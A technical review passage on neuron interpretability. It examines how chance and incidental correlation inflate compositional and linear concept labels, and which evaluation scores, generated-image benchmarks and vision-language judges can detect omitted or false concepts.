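Chance can still decide which concepts a formula names. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* compared beam-search formulas with the best possible ones. In ResNet-18, the two methods disagreed for 9 percent of units, with an average IoU of 0.073 for beam search and 0.077 for the optimum. In about three-quarters of these cases, the two formulas contained different concepts. A gap of 0.004 is small enough that another sample of images might reverse the order. The paper also notes that many combinations score about the same for units with an IoU below 0.04, which makes the choice among them close to arbitrary.

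### The IoU of an unrelated label

Suppose that an activation range contains a share $m$ of all positions and that a label covers a share $s$. If the two are unrelated, they overlap on a share $ms$, so the expected IoU is approximately

$$\frac{ms}{m + s - ms}$$

This grows with the size of the label and approaches $m$ as the label approaches the whole dataset.

| Share in the activation range | Label covers 1% | Label covers 10% | Label covers 50% | Label covers 90% |
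|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

For the top 0.5 percent of activations, an unrelated label has an expected IoU of at most 0.005, however large the label is. The average single-concept IoU of 0.059 is far above that. The three-concept formulas of La Rosa and colleagues also exceeded chance on precision, averaging 18 percent in this range compared with 0.5 percent by chance.

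In a range that contains 30 percent of all positions, by contrast, an unrelated label can reach an IoU of 0.29 just by covering nearly everything. A random region contains 30 active positions for every 70 inactive ones, a ratio of 0.43. This is higher than the expected IoU of an unrelated label, which is never above 0.30, so adding another unrelated term tends to raise the IoU. The largest terms raise it most, which explains why the search chooses broad unions of common colours for wide ranges when no concept fits.

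The scores in the lowest range also vary little across units. In ResNet-18, the average IoU there is 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with an average of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in the highest range. If the scores in the lowest range reflected what each unit responds to, they should vary more. The average rose only to 0.28 when La Rosa and colleagues replaced ADE20k with Pascal, another dataset of outlined concepts, or used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. VGG-16 is an exception, at 0.16, but for the other networks the score probably depends mainly on the sizes of the two regions.

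One remedy is to subtract the overlap that chance would produce. La Rosa and colleagues describe a variant called ImRoU, which earlier work used for this purpose:

$$\text{ImRoU} = \frac{\sum_x \left(|M(x) \cap S(x)| - r\,\frac{|M(x)|\,|S(x)|}{n}\right)}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup S(x)|}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the active region of image $x$, $S(x)$ is the labelled region, $n$ is the number of pixels in an image, and $r$ sets the strength of the correction. With $r = 1$, a label unrelated to the active region scores about 0, whatever the size of the labelled region.

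The correction is calculated within each image, though, which is a problem for scene labels. A scene label covers the whole image, so it always contains the entire active region, and the correction subtracts all of that overlap. With $r = 1$, a unit that was active only in ski resorts would score 0 for "ski resort". Calculating the expected overlap over the whole dataset would avoid this, because the score would then reflect how well the label picks out the images where the unit is active.

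### Labels from untrained networks

La Rosa and colleagues applied their method to networks with untrained weights. They found that every activation range received a broad label of the kind common in the lowest ranges of trained networks, such as "black OR blue OR grey" or "black OR blue OR sky", so they call these *default labels*. The paper describes this control in one sentence and gives no scores, so readers can use it to recognize suspect labels but not to judge how high an IoU to expect without learning.

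They then counted default labels in 128 units of each of two trained networks.

| Activation range | ResNet-18: default labels | ResNet-18: IoU | DenseNet-161: default labels | DenseNet-161: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0.27 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 95% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.11 |

The ResNet-18 layer ends in a ReLU, so activations near zero fall in the lowest range. The DenseNet-161 layer has no ReLU and also outputs negative values, so its activations near zero fall in the middle ranges. In both networks, default labels are most common and the IoU is highest around zero. The chance formula predicts this pattern if values near zero are the most common and so fill the widest ranges. A high IoU in these ranges is therefore no reason to trust the label.

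None of the labels for ResNet-18's highest range is a default label, which is good evidence that the search finds something real there. But this is evidence about the label as a whole, not about each concept in it. La Rosa and colleagues use the category *weakly specialized* for labels that begin with default concepts and end with a different one, which make up at most 3 percent of the labels in any range of ResNet-18. They have no category for the case that matters most for judging added concepts, a label that begins with a well-matched concept and ends with one that fits by chance.

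An untrained network's activations are not entirely random, although La Rosa and colleagues treat them as if they were. Random filters still respond to brightness, contrast and colour, so a union of colours may partly describe what an untrained unit does. Pairing each activation map with a different image would remove any relation between the two. If the search still returned unions of colours, the size of the labels would be enough to explain them.

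La Rosa and colleagues argue that the size of the activation range doesn't fully explain the colour labels in trained networks. They took equally large ranges from the top and the bottom of the activations and found different mixes of colours, objects and scenes in the labels. If neither range were related to the concepts, both should have received the same broad labels, so at least one must contain real information about the concepts. The small number of default labels in ResNet-18's upper ranges suggests that the strong activations contain this information.

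### Longer formulas on a measure that the search ignores

The search maximises IoU, so a higher IoU is weak evidence that the extra concepts are right. La Rosa and colleagues call the increase in IoU with formula length a "degenerate effect". Measures that the search doesn't optimise are more informative, such as label masking, which tests whether the labelled region alone produces similar activations. The table shows the averages for single concepts and for formulas of three concepts, for the top 0.5 percent of activations.

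| Network | IoU, one concept | IoU, three concepts | Label masking, one concept | Label masking, three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18, Pascal concepts | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
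| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

IoU rose in all six comparisons, while label masking fell in five. The fall doesn't prove that the added concepts are wrong, because most of the single-concept labels are scenes, which start with an advantage since masking hides nothing in a picture that the label covers completely. Pascal has no scene labels, and label masking fell there by only 0.02, much less than the variation between units. Still, label masking should have improved if the added concepts were an important part of what activates the units.

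### A fifth concept on held-out images

Linear explanations allow a more direct test. Oikarinen and Weng measured how well their weighted sums predict activations on 10,000 images not used to fit the weights or choose the concepts. In one comparison, they skipped the greedy search and kept the four or five concepts with the highest weights.

| Version | Correlation with four concepts | Correlation with five concepts |
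|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.355 | 0.377 |
| Labels | 0.296 | 0.314 |

The fifth concept raised the correlation by about 0.02 in both versions. A concept that fitted only noise would not, on average, have improved predictions on new images. The gain in the label version is more useful evidence because its concepts come from ImageNet's annotations, whereas the SigLIP version chooses its concepts with a model related to the simulator.

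We can also estimate how large a coincidence would have to be. If squared correlations add up, the fifth concept in the SigLIP version needs a correlation of its own of about

$$\sqrt{0.377^2 - 0.355^2} \approx 0.13$$

Over the 35,000 images used for fitting, the correlation between a unit and an unrelated concept is typically about $1/\sqrt{35{,}000}$, or 0.005. The largest such correlation among the 8,438 concepts in the vocabulary might reach 0.02. With so many images and so few weights, fitting noise is a minor risk, except perhaps for concepts so rare that a handful of images determine their weight.

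Adding a fifth concept brings a real but modest gain, raising the share of the variation that the explanation accounts for from about 12.6 to 14.2 percent. These figures are averages over all the units in the layer, so the fifth concept may help some units a good deal and others not at all.

The much larger gap between linear explanations (0.38) and CLIP-Dissect (0.19) is less useful for judging length, because the methods also differ in the activations they use, the model that recognises concepts and the word list. Oikarinen and Weng's score fell to 0.36 when they just switched to the 20,000 common words from CLIP-Dissect. The comparison between four and five concepts keeps the images, model and vocabulary the same, so its gain of 0.02 is better evidence about length.

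### Real correlations that are incidental

A concept that improves predictions on new images has a real relation to the unit's activation, but the unit may still not respond to it. Suppose a unit responds only to snow. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers a block 32 pixels wide, so where the unit is active on snow, its mask also covers any skis in the same block. If 10 percent of all ski pixels lie inside the mask, adding "ski" to the label adds about 11 correct pixels for every 100 wrong ones, nearly twice the ratio needed to raise an IoU of 0.059. "Snow OR ski" then scores higher than "snow", and it will probably do so on any new set of winter photographs.

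This is an *incidental correlation*. Skis do appear where there is snow, so the match isn't due to chance, but the skis don't activate the unit. Noise and incidental correlation require different controls.

| Control | What to do | Detects fitted noise? | Detects incidental correlation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled activations | Pair each activation map with another image and repeat the search | Yes | No |
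| Untrained weights | Repeat the search on the same network before training | Partly | Only if it exists without training |
| New images | Score the finished label on other images from the same source | Yes | No |
| New dataset | Score the finished label on images from another source | Yes | If the concepts appear together less often there |
| Generated or edited images | Show the unit each concept without the others | Yes | Yes, if the pictures really separate the concepts |

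Shuffling should move whole activation maps between images, because shuffling individual pixels would break up the connected active regions and make coincidences look rarer than they are. The entire search should be repeated after each shuffle, because rescoring only the final formula would ignore the luck involved in picking it from thousands. Any significance test for a formula also has to account for this selection.

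One could easily test the formulas on new images by splitting ADE20k in half, searching for formulas on one half and scoring them on the other. If the tenth concept raised the IoU on the first half but not on the second, it would probably be noise, but an incidental match like the skis would still pass the test.

A new dataset can be a harder test if the label stays the same. La Rosa and colleagues reran the search on Pascal and found similar average scores, which supports their general conclusions but not any particular label. They acknowledge that their method doesn't ensure the same labels across datasets. Many of the formulas couldn't be transferred anyway, because Pascal has no scene labels such as "bullring" or "baseball stadium".

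Generated and edited images are the best way to detect incidental correlations, because they can show skis without snow. They need checking too, since an image generator may add snow that the prompt didn't mention, much as the generated pictures of oxygen masks may have contained mist. Mu and Andreas used a version of this control when they pasted an igloo into a corridor, but they recorded the network's output. Recording the unit's activation with and without the igloo would test the formula more directly.

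Some newer studies compare their results with a chance baseline, such as randomly split units in *DUNE* (2026) and randomly mixed sentences in the PRISM study (2025). Both baselines account for the extra chances of a high score that come with more parts or labels, and both methods still score higher than their baselines. Neither baseline rules out incidental correlation, because a concept that regularly accompanies the real cause would also score above chance.

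Better search algorithms make such baselines more important. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* finds the formula with the highest IoU on the probing images among all those its rules allow. That formula may fit those images by luck and not be the best description of the unit. The paper also points out that the highest achievable IoU would approach 1 if there were no limit on formula length.

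Some formulas include a concept that the dataset can't show to be right or wrong. One beam-search result in the same paper is "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit detects ball pits except in dining rooms. But no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the exclusion affects only flowers. The optimal search returns "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and avoids the unsupported claim. Testing how the unit responds to a ball pit in a dining room would require creating an image of one.

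## Whether evaluation scores and judges can count a unit's concepts

Controls for chance and coincidence test only the concepts a label names, so they can show that one of those concepts doesn't belong but not that the label is complete. To detect both kinds of error, a score has to fall when a label omits one of the unit's concepts and when it adds a false one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al.) tested 18 scores for this, and only five passed.

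### Omitted concepts and false concepts

An omitted concept lowers a label's recall, because the label covers fewer of the unit's active images. A false concept lowers its precision, because the unit is inactive on the images that the concept adds. (Some papers swap the two names because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept, so it's worth checking which definition a paper uses.)

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images has 100 pictures of dogs, 100 of snow and 100 of boats, with no overlap. A unit is active on all the dog and snow pictures and on nothing else. AUC in the table is the probability that an image with the label activates the unit more than an image without it, counting ties as half.

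| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| dog OR snow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| dog OR snow OR boat | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| dog OR boat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

"Dog" leaves out half of what the unit responds to, but it has perfect precision and an almost perfect AUC. Accuracy hardly changes from row to row, because most of the images show no dogs, snow or boats, and every label is correct on those. Of these five scores, only IoU falls clearly for both kinds of error.

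### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. Both start with a unit and its correct concept. The concept is represented by a list with a 1 for each image that shows it and a 0 for each image that doesn't.

1. In the *missing-labels test*, change each 1 to 0 with a probability of one half. The concept is now too narrow.
2. In the *extra-labels test*, change randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has roughly doubled. The concept is now too broad.
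3. Recalculate the score after each change, and count the units for which it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A score passes if it falls for more than 90 percent of units in both tests. The tests covered eight settings, six with image models and two with language models. The image settings used the output units of a vision transformer and a ResNet-18, the hidden units of a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18, and two sets of units trained to detect features of birds, such as wing colour. The language settings used output units of GPT-2 that predict common words. The tests also included simulated units that match a concept exactly, for concepts that appear in anywhere from half of the inputs to one in 10,000.

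The table gives the share of real units for which each score fell, averaged over the eight settings.

| Score | Labels missing | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails extra labels |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails missing labels |
| AUC, as defined above | 53% | 100% | Fails missing labels |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | Fails missing labels |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails both |
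| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| AUPRC (precision averaged over levels of recall) | 96% | 99% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Passes |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For an ideal unit whose concept appears in a share $\gamma$ of the images, removing half the labels lowers AUC by

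$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}$$

This is 0.026 for a concept that appears in a tenth of the images, but only 0.00025 for one that appears in a thousandth of them, the frequency of a single ImageNet class. IoU falls by 0.5 in both cases.

Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the missing-labels test with actual subcategories, because random subsets are a crude model of a real omission. They used 400 output units that stand for broad categories and replaced each category with its largest subcategory. Correlation fell for all units and IoU for 92 percent, but AUC fell for only 54 percent and the mean activation difference for 52 percent. This version of the test is more relevant here because a label that names one part of a broad category resembles a label that names one concept of a polysemantic unit.

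The five passing scores aren't equally reliable. When labels were missing, IoU fell for only 57 percent of the ResNet-18's output units, while correlation fell for 99 percent. Cosine similarity has a different weakness, because it depends on a unit's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation in one of the bird models reduced cosine similarity's score for picking out the correct concepts from 0.90 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect. Later units can cancel such a constant, so it isn't evidence about the unit's function. Correlation is unaffected because it subtracts the averages first.

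Nobody knows the correct concept for the hidden units, so the tests used the class or category with the highest IoU instead. That is a single-concept label and may be incomplete. Removing labels at random should make even an incomplete label worse, so this doesn't undermine the results, but these settings don't test whether a score would favour the complete label.

### Scores used for multi-concept labels

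Mu and Andreas's formulas rely on IoU, and linear explanations rely on correlation. Both of these scores pass. The Describe-and-Dissect user study in effect measured recall, which fails the extra-labels test.

IoU has been shown to pass the extra-labels test only for narrow activation ranges. For the hidden units, the tests counted only the top 0.5 percent of activations as active. Oikarinen and colleagues derive the condition under which extra random labels raise IoU, which is the same as the rule for adding an OR term. Unrelated labels can easily meet that condition in wide activation ranges, so IoU would probably fail the test for the lowest activation ranges used by La Rosa and colleagues.

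A score that passes the missing-labels test can still favour an incomplete label, as IoU did when most of a unit's activity was on snow and the rest on dogs. The test doesn't cover this case because it removes labels at random, so the unit responds equally well to images that keep the label and images that lose it.

Nor does a single number identify the error. If a concept is rare and the unit is either on or off, the correlation is approximately

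$$\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

A label that omits half of the unit's activity and a label that is wrong for half of its images both score about 0.71. Reporting precision and recall separately would distinguish them, but a recall of 0.5 would not indicate how many concepts the label misses.

For a multi-concept label, it would help to report each concept's precision separately, along with the recall of the whole list. A false concept would have low precision however good the others were. In the first example, "boat" has a precision of 0, which the score of 0.67 for "dog OR snow OR boat" partly hides.

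### CoSy: testing a label with generated images

All of these scores require knowing which images show the concept, and free-form labels rarely come with annotations. CoSy (short for "concept synthesis") avoids the problem by generating the images. *LINE*, which uses CoSy as its main benchmark, describes the procedure as follows.

1. Give the label to a text-to-image model and generate a set of pictures.
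2. Pass these pictures through the network and record the unit's activations, $A_t$.
3. Do the same for a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of ImageNet or Places365, to get the activations $A_0$.
4. Compare the two sets of activations.

CoSy makes this comparison with two scores. One is AUC, calculated over all pairs of a photograph and a generated picture:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_t|}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_t} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

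The other is the mean activation difference (MAD), measured in standard deviations of the control activations:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean}(A_t) - \text{mean}(A_0)}{\text{sd}(A_0)}$$

AUC and MAD both fail the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that this failure is hard to avoid here because the control photographs have no labels for the concept. Some of them show snow, but CoSy treats every one as an example of "not snow". A score that reacted strongly to missing labels would therefore penalise a correct label because the control set contains unlabelled snow. AUC and MAD tolerate these gaps, and for the same reason they tolerate a label that omits one of the unit's concepts.

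CoSy uses the same control photographs for every label. Under its formulas, if it used equal numbers of pictures for "snow" and "dog", the AUC of the combined set would be the average of the two separate AUCs, and the same holds for MAD. So a label that correctly named both concepts could never score higher than the better of the two alone, and it would score lower whenever the unit responded less strongly to the other one.

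### Three concepts in one picture

The averaging doesn't apply if the generator puts all the concepts in one picture, as with LINE-3's joined labels. LINE-3's small gain in AUC may come from these combined pictures, or from cases where the second or third phrase happened to have a higher AUC than the first.

A combined picture makes it hard to tell how many of the concepts are right. Suppose a unit's activation, averaged over the picture, is 3 when a correct concept fills the frame, and hardly any control photographs exceed 0.8. Three concepts that each take up a third of the frame give the following results.

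| Correct concepts | Activation, one combined picture | AUC, combined picture | AUC, separate pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | About 1 | About 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | About 1 | About 0.83 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | About 1 | About 0.67 |

The last column assumes that a false concept scores 0.5, which is chance. With combined pictures, AUC is the same for one correct concept as for three. MAD falls as the correct share of the picture shrinks, but it would also fall if the generator drew the correct object smaller or left it out. Separate pictures are better for detecting false concepts, but they can't reveal an omitted concept.

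### How much CoSy's scores depend on the set-up

*LINE* acknowledges that neither of CoSy's scores passes every sanity check, so it also reports correlations from simulation on real images. The two kinds of score can rank methods differently.

| Network trained on Places365 | Score | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AUC | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-18 | Correlation | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
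| ResNet-50 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50 | Correlation | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.057 |

Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC and the highest correlation on both networks. This reversal is expected because the method tends to produce broad labels, and AUC penalises labels for being too broad but hardly for being too narrow. However, the correlations vary considerably between units, and the differences may have other causes.

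The label has a nearly perfect AUC of 0.94, but its correlation of 0.036 means that it accounts for only about 0.1 percent of the variation in the unit's activation. Some of the gap between the two scores is due to the simulator, since other studies with similar simulators got much higher correlations. Still, pictures generated from a label can reliably activate a unit even when the label explains little of the unit's other activity.

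CoSy's results also depend on the image generator. LINE normally uses SDXL, the same generator as the benchmark. When LINE used FLUX instead, its CoSy scores dropped but stayed above those of the other methods. On real images, the two versions of LINE did about equally well.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated pictures only to estimate precision, estimating recall from real images with human raters or a model that recognises the concept, and combining the two into an F1 score. They also tried combining AUC with its reverse, which measures how well the label separates images that activate the unit from those that don't. This combined score passed both tests on ideal units and nearly passed them on the hidden units of ResNet-50, where it fell for 89 percent of units when labels were missing.

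### Judging polysemanticity directly

Evaluation scores start from a label, whereas a judge can look at a unit's images and decide whether they show one concept or several. The estimates of 31 and 85 percent came from researchers who judged images this way. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* instead uses GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, as the judge.

The paper compares two groups of units. *Rosetta Neurons* are units with a close counterpart in another, independently trained model, meaning that each is the other's best match by correlation. All other units form the comparison group. For each unit, the researchers ranked 50,000 generated images by average activation and gave GPT-5.4 a grid of the top 20, with maps showing where the unit was active. GPT-5.4 answered yes or no to whether a single visual feature explained all 20 images, and wrote a short description.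 The researchers tested five sets of 100 units from each group at each model size.

In OpenCLIP, a family of vision transformers, the share of Rosetta Neurons judged monosemantic rises with model size, while the share among other units falls. The same pattern appears in DINOv2 and in image generators. The paper presents these shares as relative trends, not as a count of polysemantic units, partly because whether a unit is judged monosemantic depends on the level of detail, as it did for the unit that responds to airplanes and airports.

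The prompt allows a shared texture or shape to count as a single feature even if nobody has a name for it, which favours "monosemantic" and should prevent mistakes like the one with cradles and fire escapes. But it has no option for a unit without any clear feature. GPT-5.4 probably labels such units "polysemantic", so that category may combine units that have several concepts with units that nobody can explain. The verdict is also only a yes or no, so it doesn't give the number of concepts.

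The researchers also tried grids of 2 to 50 images. The share of units judged monosemantic fell as the grids grew and began to level off at around 20 images. The difference between the two groups stayed about the same, which supports the trend between them but not any particular share.

Some decline is unavoidable if many units have a less common second concept. Suppose the second concept appears in one in ten of a unit's strongest images, mixed evenly through the ranking. The probability that a grid of $k$ images doesn't include it is $0.9^k$, which is 59 percent for 5 images, 12 percent for 20 and 0.5 percent for 50.

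### What the prediction check measures

The researchers also tested whether GPT-5.4 could use a unit's top 20 images to predict which new images would activate it. For each of 500 units in one OpenCLIP model, GPT-5.4 was shown the top 20 images and then 10 new ones. Five of the new images ranked just below the top 20, and the other five came from the half of the dataset that activated the unit least.

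Its accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It found 70 percent of the active images, typically three or four out of five. Of the images it chose, 87 percent were active, so it wrongly chose an inactive one in about half of the trials.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can get useful information from the grids, but weaker evidence that its verdicts are correct. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* doesn't break the results down by verdict, and a correct prediction doesn't require a correct verdict. If GPT-5.4 called a dog-and-snow unit monosemantic but matched test images to both kinds of picture, it could still choose every active image. The active test images also come from just below the top 20, so they probably show much the same concepts as the grid. The check therefore can't reveal a concept that appears only at lower activations.

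The reliability checks don't compare GPT-5.4's verdicts with people's. Such a comparison would be useful, but agreement wouldn't prove the verdicts right, because a person looking at the same 20 images would miss the same weak concepts. Judges need testing on units whose concepts are already known.

### Units with known concepts

Output units are the easiest source of known concepts, because each one stands for a named class. Oikarinen and colleagues used them to test the scores a second time. They scored every unit against every candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, with 1 being a perfect result. They did this for the 1,000 ImageNet output units of a vision transformer, then again with the 400 units for broad categories added.

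| Score | 1,000 class units | With 400 broad units added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Mean activation difference | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |

When the candidate labels are only single classes, nearly every score looks excellent, even recall, which completely fails one of the sanity checks. The differences between scores appear when the candidates include labels that are too broad or too narrow. This is a reason to distrust validation on single-class units alone, such as CLIP-Dissect's 95 percent result.

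The broad units combine classes that belong together, so they aren't polysemantic. A closer test would add two output units with unrelated classes, for example "airliner" and "lobster":

$$a_{\text{mixed}} = a_{\text{airliner}} + w\,a_{\text{lobster}}$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the second concept. The tester would give the mixed unit to each labelling tool and count how often the label named both classes, only one, or something false. Unmixed units and pairs of similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, would show whether the tool also reports second concepts that aren't there.

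Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and the network recognises its classes almost perfectly, with outputs close to 0 or 1. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the 50 images with the highest activations would all show airliners, and the next 50 would show lobsters. MILAN's 15 images and GPT-5.4's 20 would include no lobsters. CLIP-Dissect's 100 would include both classes, but the method returns only one word. With $w = 1$, all three sets of images would probably include both classes. Varying $w$ would therefore separate omissions caused by the choice of images from those caused by the labelling step.

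The same unit shows a problem with the scores. If both classes are equally rare, three possible labels have approximately the following correlations.

| Weight of "lobster" | "airliner" | "airliner OR lobster" | airliner + $w$ × lobster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

When $w$ is below about 0.41, the label that omits lobsters has a higher correlation than the unweighted label that correctly includes both concepts. The unweighted label predicts the same activation for both, and the resulting error for lobsters outweighs the benefit of including them. This happens even though correlation passes both sanity checks. A weighted sum avoids the problem, so correlation can support a weak second concept only if the label also includes its weight.

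Oikarinen and colleagues list earlier studies that tested explanations on units with known concepts, including the FIND benchmark and the paper that introduced MAIA. For multi-concept labels, any such test should report the recovery rate for units with two unrelated concepts separately from the rate for units with one, because a combined average could be high even if the tool always missed the second concept.

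Oikarinen and colleagues caution that results from output units may not carry over to hidden units, because the two kinds may differ systematically. Training gives each output unit a single named class, whereas a hidden unit may respond to a pattern with no name, or to one concept only when another is present. A tool that missed the lobsters in a mixed output unit would probably also miss a hidden unit's second concept, but a tool that found them might still fail on the harder case of a hidden unit.
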